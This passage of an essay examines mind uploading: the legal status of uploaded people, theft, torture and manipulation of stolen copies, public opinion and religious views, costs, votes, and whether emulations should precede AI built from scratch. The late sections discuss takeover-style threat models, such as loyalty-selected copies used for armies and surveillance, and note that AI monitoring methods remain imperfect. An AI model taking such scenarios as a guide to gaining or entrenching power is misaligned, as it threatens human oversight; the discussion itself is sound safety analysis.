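These laws change little today, because no court treats software as a person. According to AI Frontiers, their main effect will be to stop judges from doing so later. That could matter more to uploads than to chatbots, since a judge is more likely to make an exception for software with a person's memories. Legislators could still exempt uploads, but nothing obliges them to revisit the question. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) found that none of the laws or bills it examined would expire or require a scientific review. It suggests a ten-year limit, or a compulsory review if a body such as the National Academies reports that the science has changed. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group, has challenged Utah's law, arguing that it intrudes on the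 courts' powers, and the case was pending in June.

Argentina's government, by contrast, sent Congress a bill in May 2026 to allow companies that AI agents own and operate, with no human shareholders. These companies would still need a human representative for some acts and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations when it is set up, according to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026). The bill had not become law by 27 September, when ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) reported experts' objections. If it passes, the rights will belong to the company, not the software. Ruth's upload could run a company that owned a house, and even the computer she ran on, and still be counted as part of the company's equipment.

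### Same person, heir, new person or property

Low, Wan and Wu (2022) observe in *The Future of Machines* that many people see property and personhood as opposites, so that something can own or be owned but not both. IEET's *The Right to be Uploaded* asks whether an upload would be a person, a human or just another gadget. The law could treat Ruth's upload in at least four ways, and a second upload makes the differences much clearer.

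| Legal status | With one upload | With two running at once |
|---|---|---|
| The same person as Ruth | She takes back the house, the mortgage and the trial | Both claim one house and one husband, and both face trial |
| Ruth's heir | She gets what the will leaves her, after debts | The will can divide the estate, but an unplanned copy gets nothing |
| A new person | She has basic rights but no claim to anything of Ruth's | There are two people with equal rights and no money |
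| Property | She belongs to whoever owns the file | The owner has two and may delete either |

Treating the upload as Ruth fits the view that psychological continuity is enough for survival, and it works well until somebody starts a second copy. Two uploads could split the $300,000 left after the mortgage, but a third would reduce each share from $150,000 to $100,000, so anyone with the file could make the existing copies poorer by running it again. If courts recognised only the first copy to start, a thief could get the house for a stolen copy by starting it before the other. A register in which Ruth named one copy before she died would solve this, but any other copy would inherit nothing.

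Punishment is awkward too. If the fraud carried a two-year sentence, two uploads would serve four years between them for one crime. For an upload running at a thousand times human speed, a sentence of two calendar years would feel like 2,000 years, while a sentence of two subjective years would be over in less than 18 hours.

If the law treats the upload as Ruth's heir, nobody has to decide whether she is Ruth. The law already recognizes some heirs who didn't exist when the person died. In California, a child conceived after a parent's death can inherit if the parent agreed in writing and the pregnancy begins within two years. Tom would be free to marry somebody else or the upload. But heirs don't stand trial for the dead, so people could escape prosecution by uploading, as in Walker's example of the murderer who steps into a copying machine. To prevent this, legislators could borrow a rule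 from company law, under which a company that absorbs another usually takes on its debts and can be held liable for its crimes.

An heir also has to be a legal person, so this proposal depends on giving uploads personhood. Personhood alone would protect two uploads equally from assault and forced labour. But it would leave them without a home, savings or qualifications, unless the law required whoever started them to support them, as parents must support a child.

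*Law, Artificial Intelligence, And Science Fiction* (Marinotti and Lubin, 2021) uses the television comedy *Upload* to work out what being property would involve. In the series, the company that hosts the dead owns whatever they create, and a living account holder can freeze or delete an upload. Existing law would allow much of this. The US Copyright Office registers only works by human beings, so Ruth's upload could finish the cookbook and have no rights in it. She might also be bound by terms that Ruth accepted on her deathbed. A California court can refuse to enforce a take-it-or-leave-it contract if its terms are too harsh, but Marinotti and Lubin think courts that did not regard uploads as persons would disregard how harshly the terms treated them.

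Property can still have some legal protection. A dog is property, but torturing one is a crime in every US state. A cruelty law for uploads is probably the easiest first step, because even Tennessee could pass one without recognizing them as persons. This would be harder in Ohio if its bill became law, because a court could hardly punish cruelty to something the state had declared nonsentient.

In the long run, the best arrangement is probably to make each upload a new legal person who can inherit from the original and is liable for the original's crimes. Courts could then handle any number of copies without deciding which one is the same person as the original.

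### Why a file is easier to harm than a body

Someone who copies Ruth's file leaves the original where it was, so nobody knows that anything has happened, whereas a kidnapper has to hide and feed a living person while other people look for her. A finished 2-petabyte map would fit on about 70 large hard disks, which could go in the back of a car. A fast office connection of 10 gigabits a second could send it abroad in 19 days.

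Running the stolen copy would be much harder at first. At the 2026 estimate of 20,000 chips and $40,000 an hour, few criminals could afford it. But a thief could keep the file until computing became cheaper. If the cost of computing halved every two years, the price would fall to about $40 an hour in twenty years.

Whoever runs the file can also retry any trick that fails. Suppose an attacker tries to get the password to the family's savings by imitating Ruth's sister. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 300 attempts will work. A human prisoner would soon recognise the trick, but Ruth's upload wouldn't, because each attempt would start from the same backup. Once engineers knew how to edit an emulation, the attacker could also make her more trusting.

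Torture would have fewer natural limits as well. The victim's body could not fail, and the torturer could restore her if her mind did. At five times human speed she would live through ten days in a weekend, and at a thousand times about five and a half years. A blackmailer could threaten her family that he would torture her, and offer a conversation with her as proof that he held her. The family would have no good way to tell whether they were talking to a captive upload or a digital replica made from her old messages.

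The people most likely to mistreat Ruth may be those who hold her file legally. When the DNA-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, a court approved the sale of its business, along with the genetic data of millions of customers, to a nonprofit led by its co-founder. If uploads were property, the creditors of a failed hosting company could sell Ruth in the same way. Laws against data theft wouldn't protect her, because the company would be the legal victim if a hacker took her file, and a sale by the company wouldn't be theft.

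### What each protection would fail to stop

**Controlling her own hardware.** Ruth would be safest on a computer that nobody else could log in to, which would protect her from a greedy host or its creditors. At present, the chips alone would need about 14 megawatts, and she would depend on other people for electricity and repairs. Having her own computer also wouldn't protect a copy that somebody made during the scan, before she first woke up.

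**Encryption.** A stored upload can be made unreadable without a key, and Ruth could divide the key between her sister and a lawyer so that neither could use it alone. But the computer normally has to decrypt her to run her. Some chips have sealed areas that hide running software from the machine's operator, though researchers with physical access to such machines have repeatedly broken into these areas. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, but it typically slows software at least a thousandfold. To keep running at normal speed, Ruth would need 20 million chips, half the world's stock. Without the extra chips, a year outside would feel to her like nine hours. The encryption on a stolen file would also have to resist attack for as long as the thief was willing to wait.

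**Legal limits on copying.** The law could allow one running copy and a fixed number of backups, and make possessing any other copy a crime, as possessing images of child abuse is now. Companies with offices and bank accounts would mostly obey, but criminals and hostile governments would not. Copying would leave no trace in the original file.

**Inspecting data centres.** As long as running one upload takes thousands of chips, inspectors could visit most of the data centres that could run one. Cheaper hardware would eventually make that impossible. Inspectors would also have to examine the computation to tell an upload from other software, so encryption that protected an upload from torturers would also block inspectors. Even with full access, inspectors might disagree about what they saw. Koene notes that judging whether a method of emulation avoids harm or suffering depends on basic assumptions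 in the philosophy of mind.

**A right to be deleted** would give a captive a way out if somebody knew she existed. The closest existing laws protect people's likenesses. New York's 2020 law covers realistic computer-generated performances by people who regularly act, sing, dance or play an instrument, according to *A Right to Be Left Dead*, and Louisiana's 2022 law lets individuals block unauthorised commercial use of their identity for fifty years after death. New York's law would not cover Ruth, who is not a performer, and Louisiana's would not stop a torturer who made no commercial use of her identity. The European Union's right to erasure of personal data applies only to the living. Even if a file were deleted, nobody could prove that no other copies existed. The right would also be dangerous, because anyone who could exercise it on Ruth's behalf could kill her.

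Together, these measures could restrain most companies in countries with working courts, but they would do little to protect a copy that criminals or a hostile state had already obtained.

### Whether the danger is reason enough to refuse

Someone who agrees with the optimists about consciousness and survival can still refuse to be uploaded, because captivity could be worse than death. The invented values from Agar's wager illustrate how strong this argument can be. Refusing is worth 2 to a dying person, and a good life as an upload is worth 110. With a 70% chance of the good life, uploading is worth 77, or 75 more than refusing, before she considers captivity.

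| Value she gives to captivity | Chance of captivity above which she should refuse |
|---|---|
| −1,000 | 7.5% |
| −10,000 | 0.75% |
| −1,000,000 | 0.0075%, or about 1 in 13,000 |

Nobody can honestly say the chance is below 1 in 13,000. If a captive could suffer for millions of subjective years, even the last row might understate the harm.

Arguments of this kind usually prove too much. If the possible loss has no limit, any chance of it is too high, including the chance that a future AI will rebuild Ruth from her messages and torture the copy, which she risks whether or not she preserves her brain. The possible gain could also be unlimited, since a free upload might live happily for as long as a captive might suffer. So the decision depends on how likely captivity is compared with a good life, and on whether she thinks extreme suffering is worse than an equal amount of happiness is good.

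There would be little reason to steal uploaded people for their labour if AI can do the work more cheaply, as Carlsmith's estimate suggests it could. Sadists, blackmailers and interrogators would still have motives, but an ordinary person with no enemies and no secrets has less to fear from them than a politician or a spy.

People who work on brain preservation know that uploads could be abused, but nobody seems to have asked them how likely that is. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, a 2025 survey with 22 respondents, found that 73% at least leaned towards thinking that emulation would be genuine revival. On average, respondents gave a 62% chance that emulation would one day be technically able to revive someone preserved by 2025. The report warns that someone can believe this without wanting to be emulated, since they could end up running on a system controlled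 by someone who may not act in their interests. It suggests that people who expect to be the upload may have more reason to worry. Those who expect the upload to be somebody else need not fear for themselves, but they would still be helping to create a possible victim.

Under today's law, Ruth would be right to refuse to let any company upload her. Whether to have her brain preserved is less clear-cut, because the law may protect uploads much better by the time anyone can scan it. She could instruct the custodian to destroy her brain if uploads still have no legal protection by a certain date. A dishonest custodian could ignore that instruction, so she should also give the legal power to enforce it to someone outside the company, perhaps a niece who will outlive her sister.

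## Who would choose uploading and who could get it

Members of the public worry about torture too. In *Our Futures in Mind Uploading*, Thornton, Lang and colleagues (2024) had 128 people follow an online story about two fictional uploads, then rank thirteen possible drawbacks. Mental abuse or torture came first with 95 points. Life losing its meaning got 71, and unequal access only 49. The benefit they valued most was being there for loved ones after death.

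In a 2020 survey of 82 people, just over a quarter said they would upload if their bodies were dying. In a later sample, 38% said they would. Thornton and colleagues see this as growing support, but the samples were small enough that chance could explain the rise. The later group had also spent about an hour watching and reading about uploads, which the 2020 group had not.

### What the polls show

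The best sample comes from *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023), which surveyed 1,099 adults who matched the US population in age, income and education. One question asked whether they supported people using advanced technology to upload their minds. Another first gave the arguments that uploads might live longer and use fewer resources, but might no longer be truly human. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* puts opposition to uploading at 59%. The survey's percentages usually include only people who had an opinion, so the share of all adults who were opposed may be lower. Most of the questions were about AI and its risks, which may have made people warier of uploading.

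People like the idea of living forever more than the methods for achieving it. *My hobby running deranged surveys* describes polls that a life-extension enthusiast paid for, in which a few hundred Americans answered each question. In these polls, 66% would choose to live forever in perfect health if they could change their minds later. Telling respondents that overpopulation and inequality had been solved hardly changed the answers. But only 27% favoured being preserved at death, even if they could be revived decades later to live forever, and 46% were opposed.

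In *Acceptance of cybernetic avatars for capability enhancement*, a 2026 survey of 1,001 people in Dubai, 85% viewed robots positively, but respondents accepted digital immortality less readily than other uses of avatars. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* cites a survey in which only about half of cryonicists thought an emulation would be them in the ways that matter. TechRadar's *Our mind isn't a dataset* reports that 33% of millennials want to preserve themselves using AI, but that could mean a chatbot rather than an emulation.

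### Who approves and who condemns

*What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* reports four studies by Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues with 952 people in the United States and Finland. Participants read about a scientist who uses tiny machines to upload himself by gradual replacement. His body collapses, and he wakes up inside a computer. Participants then rated whether he had acted rightly.

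People who cared more about moral purity or were more easily disgusted by sexual matters condemned the scientist more, and science fiction fans approved more, but these effects were small. In the last study, with 303 Finnish students, each extra point on a seven-point scale of interest in science fiction was associated with 0.21 of a point more approval. Each extra point for sexual disgust was associated with 0.17 of a point less approval, and each extra point for purity with 0.14 less. Together, the three explained about 9% of the variation in approval. Whether the scientist woke up in a computer, an android, an artificial brain or a chimpanzee made no detectable difference, though only about 40 people read each version.

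Laakasuo and colleagues may have one finding backwards. They report that people who condemn suicide approve more of uploading, and infer that people see uploading as a way to extend life. But their four questions about suicide all measured acceptance of it, and they say a higher score meant more acceptance. If they scored the answers that way, people who accept suicide approve more of uploading, and some opponents may see uploading as a kind of suicide.

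*Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues, 2023) reported how 1,007 people judged the same scientist. On a scale from 1 to 7, average approval was 4.58 among people who believed that death is the end, 4.21 among those who were unsure, and 3.91 among believers in an afterlife. People who felt that their lives mattered in the grand scheme of things also tended to approve less, though the correlation of −0.19 explains less than 4% of the variation. Perhaps they expect to leave a legacy and so feel less need for another kind of immortality, but the study cannot show why, and its analysis was exploratory.

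The sample was recruited through the website Prolific, and about two-thirds were atheists or agnostics. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, found that 36% of their American Prolific sample were non-religious, compared with 22% of a nationally representative one, and that the two groups differed on 82% of questions about AI. Correcting for afterlife belief alone would change little. If 70% of the 1,007 participants had believed in an afterlife instead of 34%, average approval would have fallen from 4.22 to about 4.05.

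Dolan (2021) reports in *The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload* that manipulative people approve of mind uploading more than others do, and that Laakasuo fears self-serving people will be the ones who pursue immortality. This result comes from the same 1,007 people, and their approval of a fictional scientist doesn't show that they plan to use the technology themselves.

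### What hypothetical questions can show

In the story, the scientist wakes up, so the answers show what people think of uploading if uploads are conscious and people survive the process. They also measure moral approval, and someone can approve of a procedure without wanting it.

People who say they want to be preserved may never sign up for it. If 27% of American adults really favoured being preserved, that would be about 70 million people, but only a few thousand worldwide have signed up for cryonics. *The Brits Paying To Be Frozen After Death* (Rowlands, 2026) summarises a report from a Cryonics UK training event at a Sheffield hotel, where a dozen people practised preparing a body for preservation. One of them was the first person in Britain to sign up, 40 years ago.

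Opinions can also change quickly once a technology exists. In 1969 most Americans in a Harris poll thought test-tube babies were against God's will. In 1978, just after the first one was born, more than half told Gallup they would consider the procedure if they could not otherwise have a child. The birth of a healthy baby had answered many of their doubts. An upload that seemed cheerful would be less conclusive, but many people might still believe that the person had survived. *Futures with Digital Minds* reports a median forecast that 60% of citizens would believe in digital minds ten years after the first one, though the question was about AI, not uploads.

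### Religious arguments

Believers in an afterlife approved of the scientist only slightly less than other people did. Religious texts contain arguments both for and against uploading. According to the Catechism of the Catholic Church, God creates each soul directly, and soul and body form a single nature. On this view, Ruth's scan would record her brain but not her soul. Thomas Aquinas wrote that "my soul is not I", so even a soul that outlives its body is not the whole person. A computer cannot provide the resurrection of the body that he hoped for.

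Other Christians disagree about copies in much the same way as secular philosophers. The physicist and priest John Polkinghorne described the soul as a pattern of information that God will remember and embody again. This is close to Moravec's pattern identity, except that God, rather than a scanner, records the pattern. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen imagines monks who claim to own a page in St Augustine's handwriting. They say that the page burned in 457 and that God recreated it a year later. Van Inwagen replies that Augustine never touched the new page, and that a recreated person would likewise be somebody else.

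The Mormon Transhumanist Association is much more favourable. Its members affirm that science and technology are among the means God has ordained to achieve immortality and resurrection. Mormon scripture makes this easier to accept, because it describes spirit as a finer kind of matter. The association is independent of the church, and someone can accept its affirmation without believing that a scan preserves a person.

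Jewish writers have long discussed artificial people. In the Talmud, the sage Rava creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira, who speaks to him, gets no answer and returns him to dust. Rabbi Zvi Ashkenazi, who died in 1718, decided that such a being could not count as one of the ten people needed for communal prayer. Ruth's upload would answer Zeira fluently, so the story doesn't settle her status. Jewish law also permits people to break almost any commandment to save a life, so a dying Jew's decision might depend on whether uploading would save their life.

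According to the Qur'an, the spirit is God's concern and people know little about it. The theologian al-Ghazali argued in *The Incoherence of the Philosophers* that God could resurrect someone in entirely new matter, because the soul makes them who they are. A Muslim who agrees need not object to a new body, but would expect that only God could return the soul to it. Cutting up the brain is a separate problem, because a saying of Muhammad compares breaking a dead person's bone to breaking a living person's.

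Buddhists deny that there is a permanent self to move. In *The Questions of King Milinda*, the monk Nagasena compares rebirth to lighting one lamp from another, and says the person reborn is neither the same as the one who died nor a different person. Parfit noticed that this was close to his own view. But Buddhists regard craving for further existence as a cause of suffering, which counts against uploading out of fear of death. The Dalai Lama, in conversations with scientists published in 1992, did not rule out a stream of consciousness entering a computer.

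The Samkhya school of Hindu philosophy treats memory and intellect as part of nature, separate from the self that observes them. This suggests that an upload could have a person's whole mind without having their self. In the Bhagavad Gita, Krishna compares the self's move to a new body to a change of worn-out clothes, which might seem to imply that the self could also move to a computer.

### What it costs now and later

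Sparks Brain Preservation charges $45,000, or $36,000 for people who have been paying members for two years. Preserving the whole body costs $100,000, or $80,000 with the same discount. Signing up is free, and many people could pay through life insurance. But insurers rarely cover someone who is already dying, so Ruth would probably need the cash.

Nectome's $250,000 fee pays for surgeons who wait nearby, whereas Sparks usually flies technicians to the patient. Nectome's limit is twelve minutes. Sparks believes preservation may still be good enough after 24 to 48 hours, but admits that the science is not well established. Neither price includes a scan or an upload. The first upload might need $3.4 billion in microscopes and $350 million a year for computing, and only a few hundred people could pay for that themselves.

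Optimists expect prices to fall as they did for reading DNA. The first human genome cost roughly $3 billion, and twenty years later laboratories could read one for under $1,000. The cost of running an upload would fall to $35,000 a year after about 27 years if the cost of computing halved every two years, or after 53 years if it halved every four. Even $35,000 is more than twice the world's average income per person. Scans would get cheaper too, because later customers could use the same microscopes.

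Preservation would let some people wait for lower prices. But early users could keep their lead even if prices fell as fast as optimists hope. Someone who uploaded 27 years before everybody else and ran at five times human speed would have gained 108 more years of experience than the others by the time they uploaded.

### A fortune that nobody inherits

Suppose a businessman called Victor has $14.4 billion. He spends $3.4 billion on microscopes, and AI does the proofreading. He sets aside another $1 billion, enough to run him indefinitely if computing costs halve every two years. The remaining $10 billion grows by 4% a year after inflation and spending. After 90 years he has $341 billion.

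His friend Walter invests $10 billion at the same rate but stays biological. Every 30 years, a generation of his family dies, the government takes 40% of its wealth (the top rate of US estate tax), and each person's two children split the rest. After 90 years, Walter's eight great-grandchildren have $9.2 billion each, so Victor is 37 times as rich as any of them.

Uploading explains less of this gap than it seems to. Rich families can already use trusts to avoid much of the tax and keep a fortune together, and some US states let trusts last for ever. But once the founder of a trust dies, other people decide what to do with the money, whereas Victor would still be in charge.

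His power would also depend on how fast everyone else got richer. If the economy grew by 2% a year, his share of it would be 5.7 times as large after 90 years. If AI raised growth to 4% and his returns stayed the same, his share would not grow. His returns would probably rise too, but so would those of biological people who owned the same investments.

Governments could also tax him without waiting for him to die. Britain already charges many trusts up to 6% of their value every ten years, and Canada taxes most trusts every 21 years as if they had sold their assets. The table is based on an assumed economic growth rate of 2% a year.

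| Tax on Victor | His wealth after 90 years | His share of the economy, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| None | $341 billion | 5.7 times |
| 6% every ten years | $195 billion | 3.3 times |
| 40% every 30 years | $74 billion | 1.2 times |
| 2% every year | $55 billion | 0.9 times |

A modest annual tax would therefore stop his share from growing if he paid it. But he would outlast every politician who supported the tax, and he would have 90 years to move his money abroad or campaign against it.

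Copies would add less to Victor's income than one might expect. Each would cost $40,000 an hour, so it would have to be extraordinarily productive to pay for itself. An AI could do the same tasks on about 15 chips for $30 an hour, based on Carlsmith's estimate of the computing needed to match a brain's abilities. AI would also remove much of the advantage of thinking fast, since Victor's competitors could use it too. His copies would be most useful where he trusted nobody else, such as on the boards of his companies. But each copy would remember earning his fortune and might demand a share of it.

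### Votes and remedies

Under present law no upload can vote. If each copy became a person with a vote, elections would be easy to buy. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. Suppose one of his opponents there had made 538 copies of himself and run each for half an hour to vote. This would have cost about $11 million at $40,000 an hour per copy, or about $11,000 at $40 an hour.

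Allowing one vote per original person would prevent this. Ruth's two uploads could have half a vote each, which would be reasonable on Saturday, when they have nearly the same opinions. After fifty years apart they might agree about nothing, but each would still have half the voting power of her neighbours just because both came from the same person.

A limit on copies would avoid the problem of half votes and prevent anyone from filling a boardroom with copies of themselves. The limit would become harder to enforce as computing got cheaper, and it wouldn't affect Victor's fortune, because he needs only one copy of himself to keep it.

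Public funding would address access directly. Carboncopies includes equitable access in the ethics framework it is developing. About three million Americans die each year. If the price of computing levelled off at $35,000 a year per upload, a programme covering all of them would cost $105 billion in its first year and more than $3 trillion a year after 30 years, because it would keep running every earlier upload. If the price instead kept halving every two years, the annual bill would peak at under $160 billion.

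Governments could start by funding preservation. If 27% of those who died each year wanted it, preserving them at Sparks's standard price would cost about $36 billion a year. This would give poorer people a chance to wait for cheaper uploading, but the spending would be hard to justify before anyone has shown that the method works in humans.

Annual taxes and public provision are better remedies for inequality of wealth and access than limits on copies. The best voting rule is probably one vote per original at first, and a full vote for each copy after 18 years of separate life. A rich person could still create voters, but only slowly, and the copies would have time to form their own opinions. The 18 years should be calendar years, because a copy running at a thousand times human speed would otherwise get a vote in less than a week.

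## Whether emulated people or AI built from scratch should come first

Rules about copies and votes would matter most in a world where uploads did much of the work and held much of the power. That world is unlikely if AI built from scratch (which engineers design and train without copying a particular brain) takes over the work first. Some researchers have long argued that humanity would be safer if emulations arrived before the most powerful AI. Others think that trying to develop emulations first would itself be dangerous, or that it is now too late.

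### The case for emulations first

Engineers who train an AI have to give it values and then find out whether they succeeded. An accurate emulation of Ruth would already love her sister and dislike cruelty, and people have long experience of judging characters like hers. This hope motivated the 2023 workshop. The Foresight Institute report says it depends on three conditions: advanced AI must not be too close, a concerted effort must be able to greatly speed up emulation, and rushing must not create new dangers.

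Because tyrants also have human values, the plan depends on choosing people whom others trust, copying them, and having the copies work on making more powerful AI safe. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon explains how this could give them more time. The United States was about four years ahead of the next country in building a nuclear bomb. A project with the same lead, staffed by emulations running at 1,000 times human speed, would have 4,000 subjective years to design safety measures.

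At the fivefold speedup that present chips might allow, an emulated researcher could do only 20 years of work in four years. A hundred of them would do 2,000 researcher-years of work in that time, which would cost about $140 billion at $40,000 an hour each. Five hundred human experts paid $200 an hour could do as much in the same four years for about $800 million. The emulations would be worth the extra money only for problems in which each step depends on the one before, since hiring more people doesn't solve those much sooner.

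Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) give a different reason to hurry in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*. They argue that the effects would be more gradual if emulation arrived while computers were slower. The world's AI chips could run at most about 2,000 uploads at the end of 2026. If the stock grew a thousandfold before anyone finished the first scan, that scan could become two million workers almost immediately. Eckersley and Sandberg also think, less confidently, that it would be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more emulations could then start at once. They add that if owners can protect their computing time from thieves, emulation is comparatively safe and researchers should publish their methods openly. Without that security, they think openness may make things worse.

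Andregg (2026), the chief executive of Eon Systems, writes in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* that he hopes uploads will "keep up with AI" and still have their own values, memories and relationships. He also says emulation could help to discover "intelligence algorithms" produced by evolution. AI companies could use those algorithms too, without waiting for a complete upload.

### Hanson's economy of copied workers

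Even if emulations start with human values, they might not create a society most humans would choose. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson works out what might happen if emulations became cheap before AI built from scratch could compete with them.

Suppose a skilled emulation can earn $50 an hour and her computer costs $10 an hour. Someone who runs another copy of her makes a profit of $40 an hour, so employers and investors keep making copies. The copies compete for work, and wages fall until they barely cover the cost of the computer. Biological people can't live on such wages, so they need investments, pensions or charity.

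Employers would copy the most productive people, and Hanson expects most emulations to descend from fewer than a thousand originals. The copies of one person, which he calls a clan, would know one another's strengths and weaknesses unusually well, and they could train together, bargain together and protect a shared reputation. Ruth would probably not be among the people copied most. She might live on her savings as a single copy among millions of copies of a few engineers and lawyers.

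Hanson expects the change to take less than a decade once it starts, according to the Foresight Institute's summary of his talk. Employers would select people who accept long hours, low pay and short-lived copies, so this population's values could move far from the human average without anyone editing a brain. Hanson argued on Overcoming Bias that employers don't need to know whether emulations are conscious. If he is right, the economy could grow just as fast even if none of them were.

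### Copies that act as one agent

Competition might go further than low wages. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes groups of related emulations whose members would give up their own lives for the group's aims. A company could build one like this:

1. It saves an emulation's state when she is rested, alert and fully briefed.
2. It starts a copy from that state for each short job, and deletes the copy when the job is done.
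3. It tests other copies in staged situations, inspects their software, and keeps the versions that prove most loyal.
4. It replaces every working copy before new experiences can change her mind.

Shulman thinks that using a new copy of an emulation for each task, then deleting that copy, might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour, because no copy would get tired or bored. Emulations who objected to deletion couldn't work this way, so more obedient groups would outbid them for computers.

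A government could use the same method to staff its army, police and civil service, and might assign a loyal copy to watch each of the other residents. Shulman also imagines a war in which a surprise attack destroys the enemy but retaliation kills 90% of the attackers. A group that deletes and replaces its members every day might accept that loss, which ordinary people would regard as a catastrophe.

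He also sees a hopeful use. Two hostile states could each supply copies to a joint team that inspects both countries for forbidden weapons. After each visit, the team would return to its saved state, so no inspector could take military secrets home. Groups like this might stop countries from racing to build dangerous technology, but they might also make a dictatorship permanent.

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replies that property rights and contracts can achieve most of this. An emulation could agree before copying that each copy would end when it could no longer pay for its computer. He points out that among animals and in human organisations, small groups share values much more closely than large ones, because keeping everyone's values the same takes a lot of resources. Copies who learn different jobs also change in different ways, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have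 learned. A company that always made new copies from the same saved worker would lose what earlier copies had learned on the job.

Hanson's objection is convincing for a whole economy, where specialisation is profitable. It is weaker for an army or a secret police force, because a dictator may prefer loyal officers to skilful ones. Contracts wouldn't protect the copies much either if their employer had chosen to copy someone because she was willing to sign. Cost is a better protection for now, since 10,000 emulated police officers would cost about $3.5 trillion a year at 2026 prices, but that protection would disappear as computing got cheaper.

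### What a half-finished emulation could do

Emulation research could also bring dangerous AI closer without ever producing the trusted people who were supposed to make it safe. The LessWrong post *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* starts from the fact that researchers will learn to reproduce parts of the brain long before they can reproduce all of it. An AI company with far more money and engineers than those researchers could take a useful learning rule from their work and ignore everything that makes a brain human. Salamon recognised this problem too. Faster computers, better brain imaging and better models of neurons would help people build brain-like AI.

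Researchers might avoid it by copying brains without working out how they think. In Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, Koene and Sandberg conclude that emulation work won't necessarily reveal methods that help AI much. This is a reasonable defence of mapping the brain's wiring, and even a commenter who mostly agrees with the LessWrong post is enthusiastic about some mapping projects. But the argument is weak for research on the brain's learning rules, which an upload needs and an AI company would probably most like to have.

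At the 2023 workshop, David Dalrymple presented an uploading plan for a world with only ten years until advanced AI. To save time, the plan included using AI to fill in values that a scan fails to capture. But the more gaps a builder fills with whatever makes the model work, the less reason there is to trust that the result is human. An emulation of Ruth might talk like her for half a minute, then become stranger over the following weeks as its artificial learning rules changed it.

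The history of AI suggests that emulation research may do little to speed up AI built from scratch. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* classifies 20 major advances in deep learning and finds a strong influence from neuroscience on only two. These are the idea of a neural network and the convolutional networks that process images, which date from 1989. The memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by about a day. That figure is an average, though, so it is also consistent with a one-in-1,800 chance of bringing AI forward by five years.

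### Bostrom's two transitions

If emulations arrive first and nobody uses them to seize power, they could still go on to build AI from scratch, perhaps faster than humans would have. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed this second transition in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a summary of the relevant section, emulation probably makes the first transition safer, but the overall effect is unclear because the second adds its own danger.

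The comparison needs three probabilities. Let p(em) be the chance that the arrival of emulations leads to catastrophe, p(AI after em) the chance that AI does so later if the world gets through that, and p(AI) the chance of catastrophe if AI comes first. Emulation first is safer when

p(em) + (1 − p(em)) × p(AI after em) < p(AI)

Suppose p(AI) is 30%, emulation carries a 5% risk, and the emulations' help halves the later risk from AI to 15%. The total risk is then 5% + 95% × 15%, or about 19%, so developing emulation first is much safer than starting with AI. If emulation carries a 20% risk, the total rises to 32%, and developing it first is slightly more dangerous. The table shows how low the later risk from AI would have to be for emulation first to be safer in other cases. All the numbers are illustrative.

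| Risk from emulation | Later AI risk must be below, if p(AI) is 10% | Later AI risk must be below, if p(AI) is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8.2% | 28.6% |
| 5% | 5.3% | 26.3% |
| 10% | Emulation first can't win | 22.2% |
| 20% | Emulation first can't win | 12.5% |

People who think AI is very dangerous have more reason to accept the extra transition to emulations first. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 10% and the risk from emulation at 5% would need emulations to cut the AI risk almost in half to break even.

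Bostrom's formula assumes that emulations come first, but a government or donor can only fund an attempt, which might fail. Suppose success would lower the total risk from 30% to 19%, while failure would speed up AI development and raise the risk to 31%. The attempt then reduces risk only if its chance of success is above about 8%. Critics of emulation research can accept the formula and still oppose the research because they think the chance is lower than that.

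According to the summary of Bostrom's argument, promoting emulation also looks better to people who expect emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time. Extra money can change which comes first only if the two are close. Faster progress could also save people who would otherwise die before either technology arrived, though this is a weaker reason to hurry for someone like Ruth, if her brain can stay preserved until then.

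### Whether AI has already settled the order

AI built from scratch now looks likely to arrive well before emulated people. According to the 2026 memo, emulations should follow advanced AI by several years, and AI progress up to December 2026 supports this. AI systems already do much of the programming, and some of the research, that people once hoped copied experts would do, while nobody has a validated emulation of even a worm. Saad (2025) contrasts the impressive progress of deep learning with modest progress towards detailed emulations of the human brain, which may take decades.

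Emulations would also struggle to compete if they arrived later. An hour of expert thought costs about $200 from a human and, by the memo's estimate, $8,000 to $40,000 from an emulation. An AI can draft a 2,000-word document for a few cents. The chips for one upload could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. Cheaper chips wouldn't close this gap, because they would lower the cost of AI by the same proportion. Jacob Cannell told the Foresight Institute workshop that emulation, including the scan, must cost no more than AI to be economically viable. Hanson's economy of copied workers therefore depends on AI stalling or governments stopping it.

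Engineers might reduce the computing power an emulation needs by training a smaller network to imitate it. According to the memo, the smaller network could imitate the next few seconds of someone's behaviour but probably wouldn't capture how a person changes over years. To collect the training data, engineers might have to run the original emulation through years of subjective life. The smaller network might also be only a simulation of the person.

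The memo also questions whether emulations would be more trustworthy than AI. Researchers can inspect a language model's internal activity, and they have put far more work into testing language models than emulated brains. A slightly inaccurate emulation might behave as if drunk, and even an accurate one would be in a situation no human has ever faced. These are good reasons not to trust an emulation merely because it came from a good person. But methods for aligning and monitoring AI are still imperfect, so the worry that led people to propose emulation first remains.

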